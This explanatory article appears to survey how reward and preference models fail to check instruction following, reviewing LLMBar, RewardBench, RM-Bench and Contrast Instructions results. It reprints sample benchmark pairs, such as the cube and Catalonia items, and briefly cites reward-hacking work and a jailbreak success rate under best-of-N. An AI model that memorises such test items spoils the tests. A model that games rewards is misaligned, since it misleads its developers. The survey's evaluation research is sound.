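# Reward models and preference models that fail at instruction following, and how to test them

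## What reward models and preference models do, and what it means to test them

A reward model is a language model adapted to read an instruction and a response and return a single number for how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. A preference model learns from the same data but reads both responses at once and returns which is better. Developers use these outputs to train chatbots or to choose among a chatbot's answers. One form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

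A reward model can fail by scoring a response highly when it does not do what the instruction asked. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. The instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. One response is just "96", which is correct. The other explains how to work out the area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s². It looks better but never gives the number. Zeng and colleagues built 134 pairs this way, taking the polished response from a similar but different instruction, and ran two public reward models on them. The model trained on human comparisons scored the response that followed the instruction higher in 38.1% of pairs, and the model trained on AI comparisons did so in 17.9%. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had kept the pairs that misled other evaluators, so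 these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, but they are too far below 50% to be noise.

### From comparisons to a score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how these comparisons are usually collected. Annotators see an instruction and, most often, two responses. They pick the better one or mark on a scale how much better it is. Some projects ask for longer rankings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Each resulting training example contains an instruction, a chosen response and a rejected one. It usually omits the strength of the preference and the reason for it, so the record is the same whether an annotator picked "96" because it answered the question or because it was short.

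The standard way to get from trios to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as eʳ, the probability depends only on the difference between the two values of r. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss for one trio from this:

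loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the instruction, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to instruction x. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) is the predicted probability that a judge picks y⁺ over y⁻. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all trios (x, y⁺, y⁻).

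Suppose the reward model gives "96" a score of 0.5 and the formula a score of 2.0, and the annotator chose "96". The gap is −1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.82 and the loss 0.20. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response.

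The instruction x appears in both terms, but the formula doesn't force the score to depend on it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the loss falls whenever the gap between the two scores widens, even if the gap comes from the responses alone.

### Kinds of evaluator

The literature uses "reward model" loosely, and it helps to sort evaluators by what goes in and what comes out.

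| Evaluator | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | An instruction and one response | One number |
| Pairwise preference model | An instruction and two responses | The probability that the first is better |
| Generative reward model | An instruction, one or two responses, and usually a grading prompt | Text: a verdict, a grade or a critique, after training for this task |
| Judge model | The same | The same kinds of text, without special training |

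To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the text's last token (word fragment) into a number. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write. In *GRAM* (2025), for example, the model reads the instruction and both responses and predicts a label for the better one. A judge model is an ordinary chatbot with a grading prompt, and its judgments depend heavily on that prompt. Lambert reprints a widely used one from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, but also to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so instruction following is one of many criteria.

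These boundaries are not settled. Lambert treats generative reward models and judge models as one family, while *LegalRewardBench* (2026) separates prompted general models from generative models with dedicated training. Sources also disagree somewhat about which type works best. Lambert says generative models trail other reward models on the usual tests. *RRC* (2026) reports that, among models trained on the same preference data, generative ones rank responses much better than scalar ones but add little when they supply the score in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that generative models learn to predict a preference label, and developers then have to use the probability of that label as a score.

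Evaluators that read two responses together can give a different verdict when the order of the responses changes. The usual remedy, which *LegalRewardBench* also applies, is to run each pair in both orders and average the results. Scalar models do not have this problem because they score one response at a time.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, set out the quantity to maximise. Apart from an optional extra term, it is the average over many responses of

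r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to instruction x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times likelier than it was, the penalty is 0.23. This discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. If the starting model already follows instructions, staying close to it gives some protection. But the penalty only measures distance from that model. The reward r is the only term that could register whether y does what x asked.

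Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model in the training loop. It uses the loss from earlier with β log(π / π₀) in place of r. (The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the instruction and so cancels in the subtraction.) The pairs still need labels, which often come from a reward model. In one experiment in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers sampled two responses to each instruction and scored both with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an openly available reward model. They kept the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair "chosen".

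The same paper reports scores for two responses to a request for a sentence with the word "dense". Both responses were grammatical sentences about a forest that contained the word. Skywork gave one 33.1 and the other 8.0, while a judge model that graded them against the stated requirements gave 97.3 and 96.6. If a pair like that passes the filter, the policy learns from a difference unrelated to the request.

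Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model and involves no training. The language model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N strengthens whatever the score favours, good or bad. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports a safety test in which an ordinary reward model selected the responses, and attacks with harmful prompts succeeded 32.8% of the time at N = 2 and 42.1% at N = 32.

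### What counts as following an instruction

Zeng and colleagues define instruction following as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and meeting the requirements it specifies. Each requirement is a constraint, such as "write in Spanish", "stay under 100 words" or "leave out the price". The instruction here means everything the model was asked, including earlier turns of the conversation and any system prompt, which contains the instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Some researchers write the constraints as yes/no questions and call the result a checklist or rubric.

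Following an instruction overlaps with being helpful, but a response can do one without the other. If a teacher asks for a deliberately bad cover letter to show a class, a good cover letter fails the request. Similarly, the cube formula is useful to some people, but not to the person who asked for a number.

Truth is harder to separate from instruction following. A story about a moon made of cheese can meet every requirement of its instruction without containing a true sentence. But following an instruction to calculate something includes getting the right result. In the cube example, the language model's original short answer was 144, and Zeng and colleagues corrected it to 96 before counting it as the response that follows the instruction.

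Style is a constraint when the instruction mentions it, as in a request for a formal tone. Otherwise, length, politeness, bullet points and an engaging manner are superficial quality, which can make a response to any question look good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* lists length, formatting and politeness among the features that reward models commonly learn to associate with high reward, because those features correlated with good responses in the training data.

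A single overall score mixes all of this. UltraFeedback, a grading scheme developers use to produce AI comparisons, has a judge model rate instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately from 1 to 5. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averages the four ratings. A response with 2 for instruction following and 5 for everything else then scores 4.25, beating the 4.0 of a response with 5 for instruction following and 4, 4 and 3 for the rest. A reward model trained on such labels would be correct, according to its training data, to prefer the response that follows instructions less well.

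### Testing the evaluator

Researchers test whether an evaluator can recognise instruction following by giving it responses whose correct ranking they already know. They call this meta-evaluation. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the evaluator ranks the right response first. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% on tests that ask for the one right response among four, so a score of 45% is below chance on the first kind of test and well above it on the second.

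With only 134 pairs, an evaluator that guesses at random will score between roughly 41% and 59% about 95% of the time. Both results on the cube-type pairs, 38.1% and 17.9%, fall below that range. Accuracy well below chance means that the evaluator is responding to some feature of the responses that is associated with the wrong answer.

All of this depends on the labels being right, and the labels in ordinary preference data are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two well-known sources of comparisons, where chance is 50%. For example, one AlpacaFarm instruction asks for a question that requires a yes or no answer. One response asks whether you had lunch today, the other whether you attended the meeting, and the dataset marks the lunch question as better. Both responses follow the instruction, so the label can only record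 somebody's taste.

Noise like this limits the accuracy an evaluator can score, and Lambert and colleagues put that limit at 60 to 70% for older preference test sets. It also shrinks the measured differences between evaluators. Suppose 65% of the labels are right and the errors are random. A perfect evaluator then scores 65%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 59%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 6, which a modest test set could easily miss. This is a reason to use pairs with an objectively right answer. When Zeng and colleagues used only such pairs, agreement between expert annotators rose to 94%.

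### Kinds of evidence

Pairs built to mislead, like the cube pair, can show that an evaluator scores a more polished response above one that follows the instructions better, but not how often this happens on ordinary requests, where the more polished response is frequently also the one that follows the instructions.

Another approach changes the instruction instead. Shen and colleagues took two similar instructions, each with its own good response, and checked whether a reward model scored the matching response higher. Their 7-billion-parameter models, one for each of four tasks, did so 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 82.8% for people. Because each response is good for one of the instructions, a model that ignores the instruction should get close to 50%, so this is a fairly direct test of whether the instruction affects the score at all.

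The tests also differ in where the labels come from. A short program can settle whether a response meets a word limit or includes a required keyword, but people have to judge constraints on tone, relevance or audience. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had students mark each response constraint by constraint wherever no checking program existed, and ranked one response above another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Human labels cover more kinds of constraint, but annotators sometimes disagree. In the first round, their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

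Mathematical analysis of the loss, like that of Mao and colleagues, can show that training allows the failure, but not that any particular model has it. Training experiments come closest to what developers care about, because they measure the resulting chatbot. A reward model can be more accurate on a test but less useful in training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that two dedicated reward models did much better than checklist scores on RewardBench, the general test set by Lambert and colleagues, but were generally worse at training a chatbot. Training results are harder to interpret, though, because they depend on the instructions, the optimiser and the starting model as well as the reward.

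## Tests with wrong responses that look better than the right one

The cube question comes from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that Zeng and colleagues built because they distrusted the noisy labels in ordinary preference data. On three older test sets, strong and weak language models scored about the same, with good or bad prompts. Either the models were equally good judges or the labels were too noisy to show a difference. On the hardest part of LLMBar, some of the same models scored 40 points apart.

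### Building the pairs

A hundred of the pairs, the Natural set, come from existing preference data, and most of the work was cleaning that data. The finished pairs resemble ordinary chatbot requests, except that they always have a right answer. In one pair that the researchers discarded, a user asks for help hacking into somebody's Facebook account. Both responses refuse in nearly the same words, yet the dataset marks one as better. The researchers repaired other pairs. One instruction asked for an inversion of the sentence "The trees were covered with snow", but "inversion" could mean several things. They asked instead for a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct response, "Covered with snow were the trees."

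The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, in which each wrong response departs from the instruction but tends to look better. These wrong responses came from four methods.

| Subset | Pairs | Where the wrong response comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good response to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's response to an altered instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
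| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, with a prompt to write something that looks right but doesn't help |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers |

For Neighbor, they started from an instruction x and searched its dataset for

x′ = argmax sim(x, z), over all z in the dataset with sim(x, z) < ε

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts). The threshold ε excludes near-duplicates, so x′ is the most similar instruction that should still need a different answer. A weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, wrote the right response to x. The wrong response was the dataset's own answer to x′, which came from a stronger OpenAI model or a person, so it tends to be better written. Sometimes the answer to x′ also suited x, and the researchers removed those cases by hand.

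GPTInst follows the same idea, but its pairs are less varied because GPT-4 usually swapped a phrase for its counterpart. One instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong response explains "bigger fish to fry". GPTOut is small because most of GPT-4's attempts to write a wrong response that looked good were either correct or obviously wrong. In one pair, the user wants a nickname. The wrong response offers "Nickname", while the right one first asks for an interesting fact about the user. A reader could dispute that label, since neither response supplies a usable nickname. The Manual pairs are clearer. One asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response gives one line about an independence referendum, while the wrong one is a paragraph on Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

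The researchers then filtered the candidates for difficulty. Four ChatGPT-based evaluators judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

The 94% agreement between experts comes from 80 sampled pairs. Two of the paper's authors, who had not helped write the pairs, judged each one. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs. Because the sample is small, the true agreement on the Adversarial set could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%.

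### Scores in 2023

Zeng and colleagues tested three openly available models trained on preferences. Two were the AlpacaFarm reward models that did badly on the cube-type pairs, and the third was SteamSHP, a preference model. The table compares them with general language models acting as judges. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and the last column averages the four Adversarial subsets with equal weight.

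| Evaluator | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm reward model, AI labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
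| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, plain prompt | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, best prompts | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

The Natural column may matter most to a developer. Nobody chose these pairs to be tricky, and each has a clear answer, yet the three preference-trained models got about a third of them wrong. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the models did better than chance but clearly worse than GPT-4.

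The AlpacaFarm model with AI labels scored the wrong response higher in 82% of the 134 Neighbor pairs. Random guessing would pick the wrong response 50% of the time on average, with a standard error (the typical deviation due to chance) of 4.3 percentage points, so the model did about seven standard errors worse than chance.

This result doesn't establish that the model ignores the instruction, because a model could get it either by ignoring the instruction and rewarding polish or by using the instruction but giving polish more weight. Tests that swap the instructions can distinguish the two. There is a hint in the GPTOut column, where the wrong response is an attempt at the same instruction rather than a good answer to a different one. The two AlpacaFarm models scored close to chance there instead of far below it. But with 47 pairs the standard error is about 7 points, and SteamSHP doesn't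 fit the pattern.

### Better prompts for GPT-4

GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the Adversarial set when simply asked for the better response. The best prompts raised this to 82.8%, still well short of the experts. These prompts included rules for GPT-4 to put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and to mark down responses containing more or less than the user asked for. Before judging, GPT-4 also wrote up to three questions about the particular instruction, such as whether a response gives exactly three health tips, and its own answer to use as a reference.

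The rules alone brought the score to 80.8%, so most of the gain came from telling GPT-4 what to prioritise. This suggests that GPT-4 could often tell which response followed the instruction but, without the rules, gave other qualities too much weight. With the rules in place, asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered the score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations often favoured the more polished response.

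Developers can't repair a scalar reward model this way, because it has no grading prompt and its priorities come from its training. Scalar models score each response separately, but that doesn't seem to explain why they do badly. GPT-4 scored 74.0% when it rated each response separately from 0 to 9 with a plain prompt, about as well as it did when it saw the responses together.

The researchers also found weaknesses in GPT-4 by testing it on extra pairs. In one group, they added a wording constraint to each instruction that the plainer response met and the more polished one didn't. GPT-4 scored 46.6% on this group with the rules and 55.6% with the full combination. On two-digit sums in base 9, it scored 21.3% with the rules alone, but 93.5% when it also wrote its own answer and questions first. In pairs where the user wanted an unhelpful response, GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time, while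 LLaMA-2 almost always chose the helpful response and was right only 5.9% of the time.

### How much the filter explains

The filter is partly responsible for ChatGPT's low score on the remaining pairs. Whether it also explains the reward models' scores depends on how similar their mistakes are to ChatGPT's. Suppose a reward model ranks 60% of the unfiltered candidates correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to ChatGPT's, it will still score about 60% after the filter. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will score close to zero. A score below 50% therefore means that the model did badly on the unfiltered candidates or that it shares many of ChatGPT's mistakes.

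The evaluators used as the filter and both reward models quite likely share mistakes, because they all come from the same project, AlpacaFarm. On Neighbor, the reward model trained on AI labels scored 17.9%, exactly the same as ChatGPT, and the one trained on human labels scored 20 points higher. However, SteamSHP, which comes from a different project, scored 23.1%, and LLaMA-2, which took no part in the filtering, scored 19.0%. Much the same things seem to have misled weaker evaluators in 2023, whoever trained them. GPT-4 scored well above chance on the same filtered pairs.

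The Natural set is a better guide to ordinary use, though even there the researchers had removed or repaired the ambiguous cases.

LLMBar's Adversarial average gives GPTOut (47 pairs) and Manual (46) the same weight as Neighbor (134). Counting every pair equally lowers the score of the AlpacaFarm model with AI labels from 31.1% to about 26%. Every pair is also a single exchange, so LLMBar doesn't test whether an evaluator keeps track of a system prompt or an earlier request. The more recent test by Wen and colleagues covers both.

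The most serious limitation is probably that the three reward models tested were small and early, so they can't represent the field. Researchers soon tested many more as LLMBar came into wider use.

### The same pairs in RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues put all 419 pairs into RewardBench, where they make up most of a category called Chat Hard. The other 37 pairs come from MT-Bench and contain responses with fairly similar ratings. Every pair counts equally, so the Adversarial pairs account for 70% of the category's score.

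The first results showed that an ordinary chat test reveals little about this problem. Starling-RM-34B, a large reward model for its time, scored 96.9% on RewardBench's ordinary Chat category but 57.2% on Chat Hard. The Natural pairs raised its Chat Hard score. It ranked 91% of them correctly but only about 43% of the Adversarial pairs, which were built to mislead, so it did worse than chance on those. The best reward model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 76.8% on Chat Hard and about 71% on the Adversarial pairs, close to GPT-4 with a plain prompt.

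A reward model can fail by penalizing polish. It would then do well on misleading pairs, where the polished response is usually wrong, and badly on ordinary ones. Lambert and colleagues also tested chatbots trained with DPO, using β log(π / π₀) as the score. One of them, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, got 83.6% on Neighbor, far ahead of ArmoRM's 67.9%, but only 57.3% on ordinary Chat. A penalty on polish may or may not explain Qwen's scores, but the possibility is a reason to read the two categories together.

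Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows in percentages.

| Evaluator | Year reported | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 2024 | 96.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 2024 | 96.1 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2024 | 96.9 | 76.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 2024 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2024 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| BNBT-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2026 | 95.3 | 89.7 |

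Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported the 91.4% in *Skywork-Reward*. Even if all of that model's errors were on Adversarial pairs, it ranked at least 87% of them correctly, more than GPT-4 did with its best prompts. It also did well on ordinary Chat, so it wasn't just rejecting polished responses. The 2026 figure comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, whose 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 points higher than Skywork's model of that size.

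*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the model with the highest Chat Hard score, although its main results don't include that figure. The paper reports an overall RewardBench score of 97.8% for its best model. This is the average of four categories, so the model must have scored at least about 91% on Chat Hard, even if it scored perfectly on the other three. The remaining errors at this level are hard to interpret because experts disagreed on about 5% of the Adversarial pairs they checked.

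### Better reward models or a worn-out test

Training data seems to account for much of the rise. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on a widely used mixture of 700,000 comparisons, and it scored 71.7% on Chat Hard. The same base model scored 91.4% when trained on their own selection of 80,000 comparisons. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and none of the alternatives they tried gave a better overall score.

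The new data could have helped because it contained test instructions. Lambert's team warned the Skywork researchers that about 5,000 of their training instructions might overlap with RewardBench. LLMBar takes many of its instructions from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so they appear in many other datasets. Liu and colleagues removed the suspect examples and trained again. The 27-billion-parameter model fell from 91.4% to 89.9%, a loss of about seven pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 87.3% to 88.4%. The 700,000-comparison mixture also matched more RewardBench instructions than Skywork's data did (800 against 673), but gave much worse results. Leaked instructions therefore explain at most a small part of the gain.

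A subtler possibility is that developers trained on data built the same way as the test. About a tenth of Skywork's comparisons come from *OffsetBias* (2024), a dataset in which the rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors. Training on it raised an 8-billion-parameter judge from 51.2% to 85.0% on a test of common biases, while ordinary preference data raised the same judge only to 66.3%. With OffsetBias, the judge's score rose from 23.5% to 85.3% on length bias, but only from 41.7% to 50.0% on nested instructions. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) is even closer to LLMBar. It has a language model alter an instruction slightly and answer the altered version, then uses that answer as the rejected response to the original. GPTInst uses almost the same procedure.

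Training on such pairs is legitimate. If the same model writes both responses, they should be about equally polished, so the evaluator has to use the instruction to tell which is right, which is the skill LLMBar was meant to measure. But a high score then shows only that the evaluator can handle the kind of trap it was trained on, not how it will do on other kinds.

Prompts can also be fitted to the test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes separate grading rubrics for individual LLMBar subsets. Under the Neighbor rubric, the judge must check that a response solves the stated task and not a similar one. A developer grading responses to real requests wouldn't know which kind of mistake to warn the judge about.

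Some recent judges still get many of these pairs wrong. *VERA* (2026), a method for making judges more reliable, reached 64.95% on the Adversarial set with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 70.18% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The better of the earlier methods it was compared with reached 59.63% and 57.05%, respectively. Two years earlier, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model must have ranked at least 83% of these pairs correctly. Its training data is the most likely reason for the higher score, though judges and reward models differ in other ways too.

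Checking whether the failure is gone requires tests that the developers weren't targeting. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models this way and criticized the field, including their own earlier models. They found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% didn't reliably improve results on newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from developers reusing the same approach.

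RM-Bench, a newer test, varies style separately from content. The retrained 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 89.9% on Chat Hard, ranked 71.9% of pairs correctly when the right and wrong responses matched in style. When the wrong response had the better style, its accuracy was 42.1%, again below chance. RM-Bench mostly covers factual and coding errors rather than departures from the instruction, but it exposes the same tendency to prefer a wrong response that looks better. The 2024 generation of models still had this weakness, and Chat Hard was no longer a good test for it.

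Liu and colleagues trained their 2025 models on 26 million comparisons, after removing any that shared a run of 13 words with a test instruction. The best model, which also learned from discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, scored 93.5% on the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong response. This is good evidence that better data can largely stop a reward model from preferring style to substance.

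It is less clear whether this also makes the model attentive to exactly what the user asked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) replaced the reused instructions of earlier tests with new ones written by people. In its category for precise instruction following, where guessing scores 25%, the retrained Skywork model from 2024 scored 37.5% and the best 2025 model scored 67.8%.

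## Tests that swap, delete or reword the instruction

LLMBar can't show whether a reward model ignores the instruction or considers it but gives more weight to polish. Researchers can find out by changing the instruction and keeping the responses the same. If the score depends on what the user asked, a different request should change which response wins, and a reworded request should not. Neither test is enough alone. A model that ignores the instruction passes any test that only rewords the instruction, because the responses it scores stay the same.

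### Similar questions with different answers

Each item in Shen and colleagues' Contrast Instructions test has two similar instructions, x₁ and x₂, and a response that people preferred for each, y₁ and y₂. In one item, x₁ asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and x₂ asks for those in additive models. y₁ names cyan, magenta and yellow, while y₂ names red, green and blue. Each response correctly answers one of the questions, and neither is much better written, so a model has to use the instruction to score the right one higher.

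The researchers built the items automatically from four datasets: questions from the StackExchange websites, German-to-English translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They used an embedding model called SimCSE to measure how similar the instructions were, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit keeps the two instructions similar enough to be confusing, and the upper limit, like LLMBar's, excludes near-duplicates.

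They then measured two things:

response consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂)

instruction consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁)

Response consistency measures whether, for a given instruction, the matching response scores higher. Instruction consistency measures whether a given response scores higher under its own instruction than under the similar one.

The LLaMA-7B reward models, each trained on one dataset, averaged 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency, while people reached 82.8% and 81.7%. On StackExchange, the dataset most like ordinary chatbot use, response consistency was 50.1%. A single model trained on all four datasets did no better.

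The same reward models ranked 75.6% of ordinary held-out comparisons correctly. In these comparisons, both responses answer the same instruction and one is often more accurate or better written, so a model can rank many pairs correctly without considering the instruction. Contrast Instructions removes this difference in quality by using two good responses.

The human figures come from three of the paper's authors, who voted on 100 randomly chosen items. Some of their errors probably reflect unclear items. In one, both tweets report that the American football player EJ Manuel will be the first quarterback picked, so either paraphrase would roughly fit either tweet. The tasks are also narrow. Three of the four datasets (translation, summarization and paraphrasing) each use one request and change only the source text, so they test whether a response matches a text. That is part of following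 an instruction, but it doesn't cover most of the constraints people put in their requests.

### Why ignoring the instruction gives 50%

Suppose a scorer gives each response a score g(y) that is the same under every instruction. For the colours item, there are two checks to run:

1. Under the subtractive question, the cyan answer should win.
2. Under the additive question, the red answer should win.

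If g(cyan) is higher than g(red), the scorer passes check 1 and fails check 2, and if g(red) is higher, the reverse happens. Barring ties, it passes exactly one of the two checks on every item, so its accuracy is exactly 50% however well g scores writing, facts or tone.

The argument also gives a way to read scores above 50%. Let p be the share of items on which a model passes both checks, and q the share on which it fails both. On the rest it passes one, so

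accuracy = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

An accuracy of 53.6% would mean that p exceeds q by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 65.6 points for the human score of 82.8%. These figures are approximate because Shen and colleagues' formula includes only the first check on each item. If the researchers chose arbitrarily which instruction to call x₁, a blind scorer would still average 50%, but its result on a particular dataset would vary a little by chance.

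A model can also score 50% by reacting strongly to the instruction in ways unrelated to the right answer. A score near 50% therefore shows that the model makes almost no *correct* use of the difference between the two instructions, but not necessarily that it ignores the instruction.

Instruction consistency is harder to interpret, because it compares scores given under different instructions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that the usual training loss doesn't fix how such scores compare. Suppose a model gives these scores:

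| Instruction | Cyan answer | Red answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 2 | 0 |
| Additive question | 3 | 5 |

This model picks the right answer to both questions. But it scores the cyan answer 3 under the wrong question and 2 under the right one, so it fails an instruction consistency check. The 49.4% is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the 53.6%. Only response consistency matters for best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same instruction.

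### Two repairs and a chatbot

Shen and colleagues tried two ways to improve the scores without increasing the computation needed for training. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training example with synonyms swapped into the responses, then trains on one unusual copy in place of the original. RewardFusion is applied when the finished model scores a response. It looks up training examples that closely resemble the instruction and response together, and averages their scores with the new one, giving more weight to closer matches.

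With both repairs, response consistency rose from 53.6% to 57.3% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 54.1%. ConvexDA alone accounted for most of the gain. The small gains are unsurprising, since neither method trains the model on good responses to the wrong instruction.

The researchers also fine-tuned reward models on examples in the Contrast Instructions format. Response consistency rose to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%. The researchers call this comparison unfair because the training examples have the same format as the test. Even so, the models remained almost 19 points below people. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so a developer tracking only that number would hardly have noticed the improvement in consistency.

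To test whether the difference matters in use, Shen and colleagues trained two LLaMA-7B chatbots on StackExchange questions with reinforcement learning, one using the standard reward model and the other using the model fine-tuned on contrast examples. People rated the answers to 500 questions on a scale where 0% means no, 50% means partly and 100% means yes.

| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast-trained reward model |
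|---|---|---|
| Relevance, human rating | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness, human rating | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality, human rating | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant. One user asked whether it is acceptable to order "a lemonade". The chatbot with the standard reward model answered that "lemonade" can't refer to a single glass, then added that people usually order "a lemonade" in restaurants. The other chatbot explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade.

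Relevance didn't improve, perhaps because both chatbots started from a model that already stayed on topic. A reward model that is bad at matching answers to questions may do little harm if the policy rarely answers the wrong question. The experiment also compares only two chatbots, and their reward models differed in training data as well as consistency, so the extra data might have helped in some way other than by improving consistency.

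### Preferences that reverse

LLaMA-7B was a small model even in 2023, and these versions were trained on narrow datasets. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on stronger reward models trained for general chat. For each request, they had GPT-4 Turbo write two responses, along with two opposite criteria that each favoured a different response. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is that the essay include nutritional facts and history, and the other is that it discuss the effect on the food industry.

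Without the criterion, the models couldn't know which response to prefer, and all nine scored between 49.4% and 52.3%, close to the expected 50%. When the researchers added the criterion to the input, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, reached 87.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1%. On a sample of 100, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time. UltraRM does use this part of the instruction, so the near-random scores on Contrast Instructions don't generalize to all reward models.

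The criteria make the test fairly easy, though, because they almost describe the winning response. When the researchers replaced them with a short story about who was asking and why, UltraRM's accuracy fell to 77.3%, while people still agreed with 95% of the labels.

UltraRM did much worse when the instruction conflicted with its usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbot answers, and added a request for bad examples that an assistant should not imitate. A model that followed this request would usually pick the answer that people had voted against. UltraRM agreed with the human votes 77.1% of the time without the request and 71.9% with it, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 72.0% to 39.3%. The added text also asked for higher ratings for poor responses. That is a reasonable instruction for a judge model but an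 odd one to include in a user's message scored by a scalar reward model, so the wording may explain some of UltraRM's failure.

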